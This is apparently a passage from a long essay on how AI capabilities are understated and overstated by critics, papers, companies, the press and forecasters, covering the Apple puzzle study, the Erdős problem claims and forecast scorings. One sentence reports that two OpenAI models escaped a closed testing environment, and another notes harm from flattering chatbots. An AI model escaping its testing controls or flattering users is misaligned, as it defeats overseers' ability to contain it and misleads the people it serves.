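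Scherer argues that this shared belief keeps investors making an enormous bet on AI. The eight most valuable US companies are all heavily invested in it and make up nearly 40% of the value of the S&P 500 stock index. Much of the money for data centers is borrowed, and many of the loans come due within a few years. If AI earns money more slowly than lenders expect, a crash could follow even if the technology eventually transforms the economy. When politicians accept that a transformation is imminent, they debate only how to manage it, which suits the companies.

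Scherer also believes that AI isn't making workers more productive, but his argument for this is weaker. He cites a 2025 study in which AI tools slowed programmers by 19% while the programmers thought they were working faster. Tools have changed a lot since then, and by May 2026 Anthropic was saying that Claude had written 80% of the code added to its software. That figure doesn't measure productivity, though, since a company can produce more code without producing better software. Scherer's warning about loans would still hold if AI proved useful but profits arrived late.

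His argument and the case against underclaiming can therefore both be right. Investors may overestimate how soon AI will make money while officials underestimate what it can already do. If share prices fell because profits came later than investors expected, a regulator would be wrong to conclude that the technology was weak.

### Critics who lose their audience

Bowman, a researcher in natural language processing (building software to handle human language), has contributed most to the case against underclaiming. He studies how papers in his field misreport the failures of AI systems, and he gives two arguments that such misreporting does harm.

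One argument concerns people whom AI is hurting now. Suppose a company screens job applications with a program that saves time but is biased against women. A critic who wants the company to stop using it says the program doesn't really understand language. The manager can see that it sorts applications well enough for her purposes, so she decides the critic doesn't know what he is talking about. When he then tells her about the bias, she ignores him.

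Bowman's argument assumes that operators can tell whether their systems work, but often they can't. Officials in Michigan trusted MIDAS while it was falsely accusing thousands of people of fraud, and a critic who dismissed the program outright would have been right. The argument is strongest where success is easy to see and harm is hidden, as with a fast program whose bias can't be seen in any single decision.

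The argument also assumes that a manager would act on a warning from someone she trusted. Bowman himself observes that a system's operator is often not the person it harms. A manager who bears none of the harm may ignore even the most careful critic, who would do better to go to a court or a regulator. Exaggeration would hurt the critic there too, because the company's lawyers could discredit him by demonstrating the program. Bowman offers no experiment showing how much credibility critics lose this way, so the argument rests on a plausible account of how people judge experts.

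### Unprepared for systems that work

Bowman also argues that some harms arrive only when the technology works well, including more effective mass surveillance and misinformation campaigns. To prepare for them, researchers and officials need to know what systems can do, and outsiders won't pay for preparation if experts keep telling them there has been little progress. He adds that capable systems will be useful before anyone has shown them to be safe, so people will have a strong reason to use them too early.

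Bowman then argues that even a small risk of a global catastrophe calls for a dramatic response. This is the most disputable step, because it gives no guidance on which response to choose. He admits that none of the arguments for catastrophic risk is conclusive. He also thinks good skeptics are useful, because if the fears rest on a misunderstanding, correcting it would free up money and make regulators less likely to overregulate a useful technology.

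*Capabilities Denial*, a LessWrong post that GPT-4 drafted from a user's instructions, makes the cruder argument that underclaiming is a kind of science denial. According to the post, some critics, including experts on bias, insist that AI is much weaker than it is and see its weakness as the main danger. The post claims that the public mistakes them for experts on capability and so underestimates the risk of catastrophe. It recommends treating these critics like climate change deniers.

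The comparison with climate change denial is poor because people who deny climate change reject a conclusion supported by decades of measurements, while an accurate statement about what AI can't do may become false within a year. One commenter on the post objected to its focus on public relations and said the aim should be to help people better understand what AI can do now and might do soon.

Casey Newton, a technology journalist, is a better-known advocate. Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, summarizes Newton's division of the debate into people who think AI is real and dangerous and people who think it "is fake and it sucks." Newton complains that the second group focuses on present limitations and misses the advances. Riley replies that Newton misdescribes both who the skeptics are and what they believe. Newton blames Marcus for inspiring the second group, but Marcus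 expects superintelligence eventually and thinks AI is already dangerous.

The capabilities denial argument is more persuasive when it concerns the speed of AI progress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) blames "exponential blindness" for people's repeated surprise at AI. By its account, the length of task that AI can reliably complete doubles every five to seven months. At that rate, an official who relies on a two-year-old assessment underestimates that length by a factor of 11 to 28. The essay says that on the same day University of Pennsylvania researchers argued the trend was about to level off, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued it.

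The trend toward AI completing longer tasks may not continue for another two years, and longer tasks aren't necessarily more dangerous. People who want early action reply that they don't need certainty, because safeguards are slow to build, some harm is permanent, and a government can stop preparing if the preparations turn out to be unnecessary. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes a similar strategy from RAND, a US research organization. Because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will go, RAND recommends spending money now to keep options open, for example on emergency plans and tools to verify international agreements.

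This argument works well for measures that are useful in every case, but less well for restrictions on who may build powerful AI, because those can also be hard to undo. If a government lets only three companies train the best models, those companies may soon have enough influence to keep the restriction in place. Marcus's fear of concentrated power therefore counts against some of the precautions that fear of irreversible harm seems to favor.

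### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with neither side. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that this will transform society suddenly. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word isn't meant to belittle AI.

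Their argument depends on the delay between improving a model and that improvement affecting the world. Someone has to turn the model into a product, and then people and organizations have to change how they work. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around it. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but at most 3.5% of working hours involved it.

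Narayanan and Kapoor think that benefits and risks come mainly from the use of AI, so they believe society will have time to respond. They would keep people in control by limiting the power of AI systems, with audits, monitoring and automatic shutoffs, rather than by trying to give the systems perfect goals. They say safety research has produced a great many useful ideas when it is judged by whether it makes accidents less likely. Marcus is much harsher about research sponsored by people who fear extinction, which he says has delivered no working solution to the core problem.

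"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its makers' intentions on a disastrous scale, a speculative risk. In the paper's sense, a speculative risk is one that may actually be zero, and research could find out whether it is. Astronomers faced this kind of uncertainty in early 2025, when they gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further observations effectively ruled out a collision. The risk of nuclear war is different, because no amount of observation today can reveal whether there will be one.

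"AI as Normal Technology" describes a dilemma for governments. If superintelligence is coming, it may be wise to keep powerful AI in a few hands. If AI is normal, that policy makes things worse by concentrating power and leaving everyone dependent on a few companies. Spreading AI widely avoids that concentration but is dangerous if superintelligence is coming. The paper argues that a compromise between the two policies won't work, though some measures, such as transparency, help either way. It favors resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to cope with whatever happens, and rejects efforts to stop powerful AI from spreading.

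Slow adoption is less reassuring about misuse than about the use of AI in hospitals or factories, because a criminal doesn't need a safety board's approval or a new factory layout. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the best defenses against misuse, such as email filters and fixes for security flaws, lie outside the model, and that defenders can use AI too. But many defenders are large organizations, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say are slow to adopt new technology.

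The claim that risk comes mainly from use also looks weaker now. According to Fortune, two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a closed testing environment in 2026, before more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing development. If those models were dangerous, they were dangerous while OpenAI was still testing them.

Another objection, made in *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026), is that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, including managing other AI systems. If it will, people won't remain a bottleneck for long. theahura sees no reason to think any human task is out of reach, since a company can pay people to record themselves doing it and train a model on the recordings. For many office tasks, it may be right to expect skeptics to show why AI couldn't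 learn them. But the argument doesn't address limits outside AI, such as the years a drug trial takes or a law that requires a human signature.

Narayanan and Kapoor have revised their position several times. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They note that the harm some people suffer from flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections hadn't happened. They also say they should have made it clearer that they recommend resilience against gradual harms as well as catastrophes.

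The larger change concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The original essay treated it as possible but predicted a gradual increase in automation. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July speech to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. In September he wrote that a fully closed loop, with no people involved, is where human control could fail, and that it is a better target for regulation than computing power. He still doesn't think such a loop would necessarily lead to superintelligence. He observes that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need people and release products only moderately faster.

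In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization in November to study these questions. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but mostly on tasks whose answers are easy to check. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, so a later result could count against their view. The 2025 essay also made predictions that could prove wrong, such as that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

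Some critics of AI think even calling it "normal technology" is too accommodating. Watters (2026) rejects the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk about AI in education. Vinsel, who coined "criti-hype," accepts a version of it. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) says people are taking up generative AI in the most normal way imaginable, and finds it boring.

### Capability and regulation

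People who think AI is powerful disagree about whether to regulate it, and so do people who doubt that it is. Both sides often assume instead that the first group wants regulation and the second doesn't.

| | Wants stricter control of AI companies | Resists strict control |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinks AI is, or soon will be, extremely powerful** | Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic over the risk of extinction | Donald Trump, who tells other governments that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins |
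| **Doubts that superintelligence is near** | Gary Marcus, who expects today's AI to cost lives | Matt O'Shaughnessy, who warned in 2023 against licenses for training |

Coxon wants governments to regulate AI at home and internationally, as The Daily Wire (2026) reported with evident distaste. Trump's boast about a race, which Sinha reports he made at the United Nations in September 2026, shows how a leader can treat AI's great power as a reason to hurry, though it isn't a careful estimate of capability. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports Marcus's complaint that the White House lets companies police themselves.

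O'Shaughnessy fits his cell least well, because he opposed licenses for training but wanted governments to do more about privacy and civil rights. Narayanan and Kapoor would be even harder to place, because they expect very capable AI and reject limits on its spread, but would consider regulating a closed loop of self-improvement.

Four examples can't show how common each combination is, but they support the doubt about the budget model's larger total for overclaiming. An official who learns that AI is stronger than she thought may decide that her country has to build it first.

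## How papers, companies and the press misstate capabilities

Few officials or investors test AI systems themselves. They rely on research papers, company announcements and news stories, any of which can misstate an accurate result, whether it shows an AI system succeeding or failing.

### Old failures cited against new systems

Bowman based his case against underclaiming on how researchers in his own field cite one another. In 2017, Jia and Liang tested programs that answer questions about a passage of text, using an algorithm that altered the test items in a way that fooled the programs but not people. The best program they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the ordinary test and 39 on the altered one. By 2019, a newer program scored 69 on the altered test, making about half as many errors. Yet in 2020 an award-winning paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems,"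 and other widely cited papers used it in much the same way. Jia and Liang's result was accurate, but the later writers didn't say which programs it described.

The problem arises partly because studying a system's weaknesses takes time. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers analyzing language models from a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT, which came out in 2018. The median gap between a model's release and the analysis being published was nearly three years, compared with two years at another conference later that year.

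Ten papers is a small sample, but a gap of that size can matter a lot. On one test of common sense, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa scored 96%. DeBERTa was newer, and researchers could have studied it with the same methods. Anyone who read widely at the time would have compared the strengths of new systems with the weaknesses of old ones.

Some tests also exaggerate weakness by design. To build an adversarial test, people collect only questions that a particular model gets wrong. If a model answers 98% of ordinary questions correctly, a test made from the other 2% gives it a score of zero. A model that is right only half the time would also get zero on a test made from its own errors. Bowman points out that even a careful person could score zero on a test like this, because people disagree about the right answers to many questions about language. Adversarial tests help researchers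 find weak points, but some people who cited the scores didn't mention how the testers chose the questions.

Bowman presented much of this as a well-meant reaction to hype. Some readers of his draft thought the motives were more ordinary. A researcher who proposes a new method wants the existing ones to look bad, and someone writing a broad survey may copy an old description without checking it. One reader gave the example of Delphi, a program for judging ethical questions. Its makers compared its score of 91% with 52% for the general-purpose model GPT-3, but GPT-3 reached about 84% with a better prompt and a few examples, so the comparison exaggerated Delphi's advantage.

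Bowman agreed that he had been too charitable about some of these writers. The objection affects the remedy, because researchers who understate other people's systems to promote their own would keep doing it even if companies stopped exaggerating. Because Bowman chose the cases himself, they prove that the practice exists but not how common it is.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, set off a much more public dispute about AI's limits. The researchers tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that could be made gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed, from 31 for five disks to 255 for eight and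 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be together.

The models did well on easy versions of the puzzles but got almost nothing right beyond a certain difficulty. Near that point they wrote out less reasoning, though they had room for more. Giving them the correct method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models hadn't developed general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks, and suggested that current methods might be running into fundamental barriers. They acknowledged that puzzles test only a narrow part of reasoning. Major newspapers covered the paper, and some critics of AI took it as proof that language models can't reason.

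Some of the failures were the testers' fault. With a boat that holds three people, River Crossing has no solution for more than five pairs, but the Apple team marked models wrong for failing to solve larger versions. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro using only solvable versions. Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across when the boat held four. Impossible puzzles don't explain every failure, though. One of the models Apple tested also failed a solvable version with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

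The Tower of Hanoi results are harder to dismiss. Lawrence Chan reran this test for an essay published the same month, *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. With nine or more disks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the full answer was too long, give the correct algorithm and then list wrong moves without working them out. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

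Claude wrote most of Lawsen's reply, and according to The Decoder, a technology news site, Lawsen meant it as a joke and was surprised when people shared it as a serious rebuttal. Its main argument is that the models failed because the answers were too long. But by Lawsen's own calculation in the corrected version, the models had room to list the moves for 12 or 13 disks, and most of them failed before nine. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reduced the length problem by asking for only a few moves at a time, and Gemini still struggled from about eight disks.

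The Apple team had therefore found a real weakness, since these models couldn't reliably carry out hundreds of steps by hand. Chan objects that this is very different from being unable to reason. Chan would probably make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves too, and would write a program instead. The essay compares the paper to earlier claims about the limits of neural networks, the kind of software behind language models. In the 1960s Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a single-layer network can't represent a simple logical function, but later networks had more layers.

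Tests since then have given mixed results. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built from language models that completed a Tower of Hanoi task of more than a million moves without a mistake. But Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle and still found sudden drops in accuracy, often of more than 50% (*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*). One of the six, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was over a year old by then, so Bowman's complaint about old models applies to part of this evidence.

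Utsho and colleagues interpret a sudden drop as a sign that models rely on shortcuts, because they expect real reasoning to get worse gradually. But their own formula shows that a constant error rate can also produce a sharp drop. A solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has an 88% chance of finishing without an error with seven disks, 36% with ten and less than 2% with twelve. A constant error rate doesn't explain everything the Apple team saw, however, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong within 50 with twelve.

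### How accurate results can oversell

Companies can exaggerate their models' capabilities even when every number they publish is accurate. When a company releases a model, it usually features the benchmarks on which the model beats its competitors, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. Suppose two equally good models each win 10 of 20 tests by luck. If each company publishes only the 10 tests its model won, each can show its model winning every test it reports.

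Even a complete set of scores can mislead. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training ended and much worse on later ones, which suggests it had seen the earlier problems in training. Another program classified photographs of skin lesions accurately but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often include one. Mitchell thinks benchmark scores rarely predict what a system can do in the real world. That may be too strong for programming, where models have become much more useful as their scores have risen.

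A demonstration shows that a system succeeded at least once, but not how often it fails. If a robot folds a shirt properly one time in ten, a company that films 20 attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one good video.

Ambiguous words like "reasoning" can also make a modest result sound larger, a practice that LaCroix and colleagues call "glosslighting." Another of their examples is "introspection," which in one technical usage means only that a model can predict its own outputs better than another model can. The ambiguity of "alignment" matters more for safety, because a minister may take the word to mean that a system shares human values when its developer has shown only that it does well on a narrow measure of what people prefer.

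LaCroix and colleagues analyze the words but don't test how readers interpret them, and the effect may vary. "Hallucination," the usual term for a model's false statements, makes software sound as if it has a mind, but it also warns people that the software makes things up.

Ambiguous words can also lead people to understate capabilities. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, which they defined as the connection between language and the world outside it. Bowman finds their argument sound under that definition, but he shows that other researchers cited it as if it were evidence that language models perform badly. A program could be excellent at translation without learning meaning in this sense.

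Some claims are too vague to test. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses "deep hype" for promises to transform civilization at some undefined future time. Promoters of general intelligence can change what they mean by it and carry on, whereas a narrowly defined product such as insulin can clearly fail, and its promoters then struggle to recover. The paper is theoretical and based on selected statements by industry leaders, and its argument applies less well to those who commit to a date and a task.

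### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems when he died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, of the University of Manchester, runs a website that tracks them. In October 2025, people at OpenAI used GPT-5 on some of the problems the site listed as open.

A claim about GPT-5 became more exaggerated as people repeated it, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open." Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems." Bloom, whose site lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation," as Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) reports. On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know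 of a paper that solves the problem, and GPT-5 had found such papers.

Sellke's words were accurate. "Found solutions" was also true, in the sense that GPT-5 had located existing ones. But "previously unsolved" was false, and it led readers to think that GPT-5 had worked out the solutions itself. The Decoder says that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, used the ambiguous phrase even though he knew what GPT-5 had done. The correction also changed as it spread. The Decoder quoted Bloom as saying "misinterpretation," which puts less of the blame on OpenAI.

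The researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts. Some commentators were then too dismissive of the model. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, called the blunder the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was getting "fuzzier" and wrote that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet. But a vice president's careless post is weak evidence about a model's abilities. Finding papers that the list's maintainer had missed is also useful, and the mathematician Terence Tao considered literature searches the most immediate use of AI in his field.

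Over the following months, AI solved several of the easier Erdős problems. Some people concluded that all the problems were trivial and had stayed open only because nobody had tried them. In April 2026 Bloom responded with a list of ten important ones. He expected AI to make progress on at least a couple of them eventually, and it solved one about a month later.

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row give eight pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs grows barely faster than the number of points, like *n* raised to a power that approaches 1 as *n* grows. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this by finding arrangements in which the power stays a fixed amount above 1. Will Sawin, a mathematician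 at Princeton, then showed that the power can be at least 1.014.

This time OpenAI had outside mathematicians check the proof before the announcement. Nine mathematicians, including Bloom, also wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), in which they admired the result but were careful about what it showed. Timothy Gowers had at first misheard that the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be obsolete. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things until it got lucky. Bloom thought people had missed the construction partly because few had seriously tried to disprove Erdős's conjecture.

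The October mistake seems to have made people more careful in May. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem* reported that the new claim faced heavier scrutiny than OpenAI's earlier ones, and reminded readers of Weil's post. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* judged that OpenAI had been more careful this time. Bloom's support probably helped, since he had publicly corrected the company seven months earlier. Nobody measured how much either event changed people's trust, so this evidence is only suggestive.

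Independent checking can make up for much lost trust. Suppose that after October an audience gave OpenAI's next big claim in mathematics a 30% chance of being true. If outside experts always approve a correct proof and approve a faulty one 5% of the time, their approval raises that chance to about 90%. Few claims about AI are as easy to check as a proof, so a company that has exaggerated would find it much harder to regain trust in a claim that its model is safe.

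The May announcement also left out information that would help people judge the model. Outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's working, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Smithsonian magazine quotes Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist who studies computing, complaining that OpenAI disclosed nothing about its prompts, training data or computing power. The proof is correct either way, but one success doesn't show how often the model would solve equally hard problems.

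A real breakthrough can also make people too ready to believe the next announcement. In June 2026 Ochigame and a group of mathematicians issued the Leiden Declaration, which warns about headlines that publicize unvetted results.

### Which risks the press covers

Journalists can influence safety priorities by covering some risks more than others, even if they misstate nothing. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 English-language articles about AI from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the harms described and sort them into seven categories. On a sample of 300, its sorting agreed closely with the researchers' own.

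Coverage differed between countries. Economic, social and environmental harms appeared in 45% of the South African articles, 37% of the American ones and 25% of the Israeli ones. Malicious use appeared in 39% of articles in Australia and 31% in the United States. Harm from the way people interact with AI, which includes relying on it too much, was the least covered category in every country, at about 9% of articles overall. Overreliance is one of the main dangers for people who have heard exaggerated claims about what AI can do.

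American outlets also differed by political leaning. An article could count in more than one category.

| Harm covered | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

The percentages don't show how coverage differed within a category. Under discrimination, right-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives, while left-leaning ones wrote about mortgage software that turned down people of color. In the category that combines unsafe and unreliable systems, left-leaning outlets tended to describe AI's shortcomings, such as safeguards that break easily, while right-leaning outlets tended to describe extinction and loss of control. This suggests that in the United States the left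 hears more about harm from AI's failures and the right more about harm from its capabilities. But Allaham and colleagues give examples of this contrast without counting how often each kind of coverage appeared, and their right-leaning group contained only about 460 articles.

The researchers could download only about a sixth of the articles they found, partly because many were behind paywalls, so the sample may not represent newspapers that charge their readers. They also counted which harms the articles mentioned but did not check whether the articles described AI's abilities correctly. More coverage of malicious use could mean journalists are exaggerating the danger, or reporting it accurately while others neglect it.

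It is even harder to show how what people read affects what they decide. Mitchell argues that metaphors affect regulation. People who think of AI as a tool may want to regulate it like a medical device, and people who think of it as an agent that could go rogue may want to limit the computing power used to train it. That is plausible, but an official could also pick the metaphor that suits a policy she already favors. Researchers can't separate these explanations by studying texts alone. They would need to compare the decisions of similar officials who had read different things. Transcripts of Senate hearings are closer to decisions than news stories are, but a senator who brings up a risk may never vote to fund work on it.

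## How forecasts of AI progress compare with what happened

Todd (2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

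Todd's own forecast was too cautious, although many readers had accused him of believing company hype. In August 2025 he joined LEAP, a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. He predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 94% in September 2026. Most of the panel had predicted lower scores than he did. An official who used his forecast to schedule a safeguard would have finished it more than three years late.

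He gives two reasons for his mistake. He couldn't tell whether the faster AI progress of 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. Going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% in a year might expect 6% and then 8% in the next two years, but if the score keeps doubling, it will be 8% and then 16%.

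Todd's finding that most groups expected too little progress is more secure than his ranking of the groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports their forecasts for METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. The horizon was 1.5 hours when they answered. For the end of 2026, the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours, the median expert 3.4 and the public 3. According to Todd, models passed three hours in April. Superforecasters were no more cautious than the experts on this measure, and they expected models to reach eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did.

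The misses are also correlated, because better models raise scores in mathematics, programming and long software tasks together. One unexpected acceleration can make a forecaster wrong about all of them. Todd's results are therefore strong evidence that forecasters underestimated progress in 2025 and 2026, but weaker evidence that people habitually underestimate AI.

Earlier checks rated the experts' forecasts more favorably. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their predictions "just right" overall. Yet Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, found that language models' progress in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. Both findings can be true because the milestones ranged from writing school essays to folding laundry, and slow progress with robots could offset fast progress with text.

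### Famous problems in mathematics

The largest known forecasting error was about mathematics. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. According to Todd, their median estimate in December 2024 was that AI wouldn't solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry $1 million each, until about 2054.

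On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow (Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). OpenAI's AI also proved the Yang-Mills result, which concerns the mathematics behind particle physics. Physicists chosen by the company affirmed the computer-checked version in November (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*).

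On November 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of code. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the community that maintains Lean, the program that checked the proof, declared "full confidence" in it on November 21.

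The researchers' median forecast of 2054 was about 28 years too late. A median forecast leaves earlier success possible, so one solved problem could have been a fluke. Three solved in one autumn are much harder to attribute to chance, even though a person guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis.

Later forecasts were better but still too low. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, which is about 6% a year if spread evenly over 15 years. The experts disagreed widely (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The most optimistic quarter put the chance at 81% and the least optimistic quarter at 30%. Todd gave it 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, formerly the head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the breakthroughs in mathematics, though Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast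 "pure fantasy."

Unlike benchmark answers, solutions to open math problems can't have appeared in a model's training data. But famous successes don't show how often AI fails. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) counted 717 named open problems in papers where AI did a substantial part of the work. Of these, 103 remained open and 93 were only partly solved. This count probably overstates AI's success rate, because mathematicians are more likely to write a paper when the AI makes progress.

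A fixed list of problems gives a fairer picture. FrontierMath includes a separate set of 49 open problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, reports that by autumn 2026 AI had solved five of them alone and five with people. The survey also claims that AI can solve a typical well-defined research problem 90% of the time. Ten out of 49 is about 20%, so the survey overclaims by its own figures, although AI's record was already far better than most experts had expected.

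### Forecasters who came closer

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found much smaller errors when it scored forecasts for 2025. Around the start of that year, 421 people had submitted predictions of benchmark scores, company revenue and a few other things to the AI Digest, a newsletter. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

| Measure | Who made the forecast | Forecast | Result |
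|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (security tasks), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
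| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Both scorings use 40% as the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025. Their results differ partly because Todd's scoring covers 2026, when the score more than doubled, and partly because the forecasters were different. The AI Digest respondents expected a higher score by the end of 2025 than Todd, writing several months later, expected by the end of 2026.

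Most of the 421 respondents had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The group's forecasts for 2025 benchmarks were roughly right, although people who worry about AI this much are often accused of exaggerating its progress. Respondents who expected such machines sooner scored about as well as those who expected them later.

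The forecasters also had some luck with the survey's timing. Soon after it opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath score from about 2% to 24% and made forecasting much easier for anyone who answered after that.

The respondents' worst miss on a benchmark was on Cybench, which tests cybersecurity skills. Some ignored the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might make their models look dangerous. The respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI thinks they were right to doubt that AI could invent new kinds of threat, but they underestimated how much it could help someone with only basic training. Events with a 30% chance happen fairly often, so this miss means little by itself. It is more worrying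 alongside Cybench because both errors concern dangerous capabilities.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting and came third of the 421, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too optimistic about most benchmarks and far too low on revenue. She then made predictions for the end of 2026, including that the best model would score 169 on an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Two models had that score by October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

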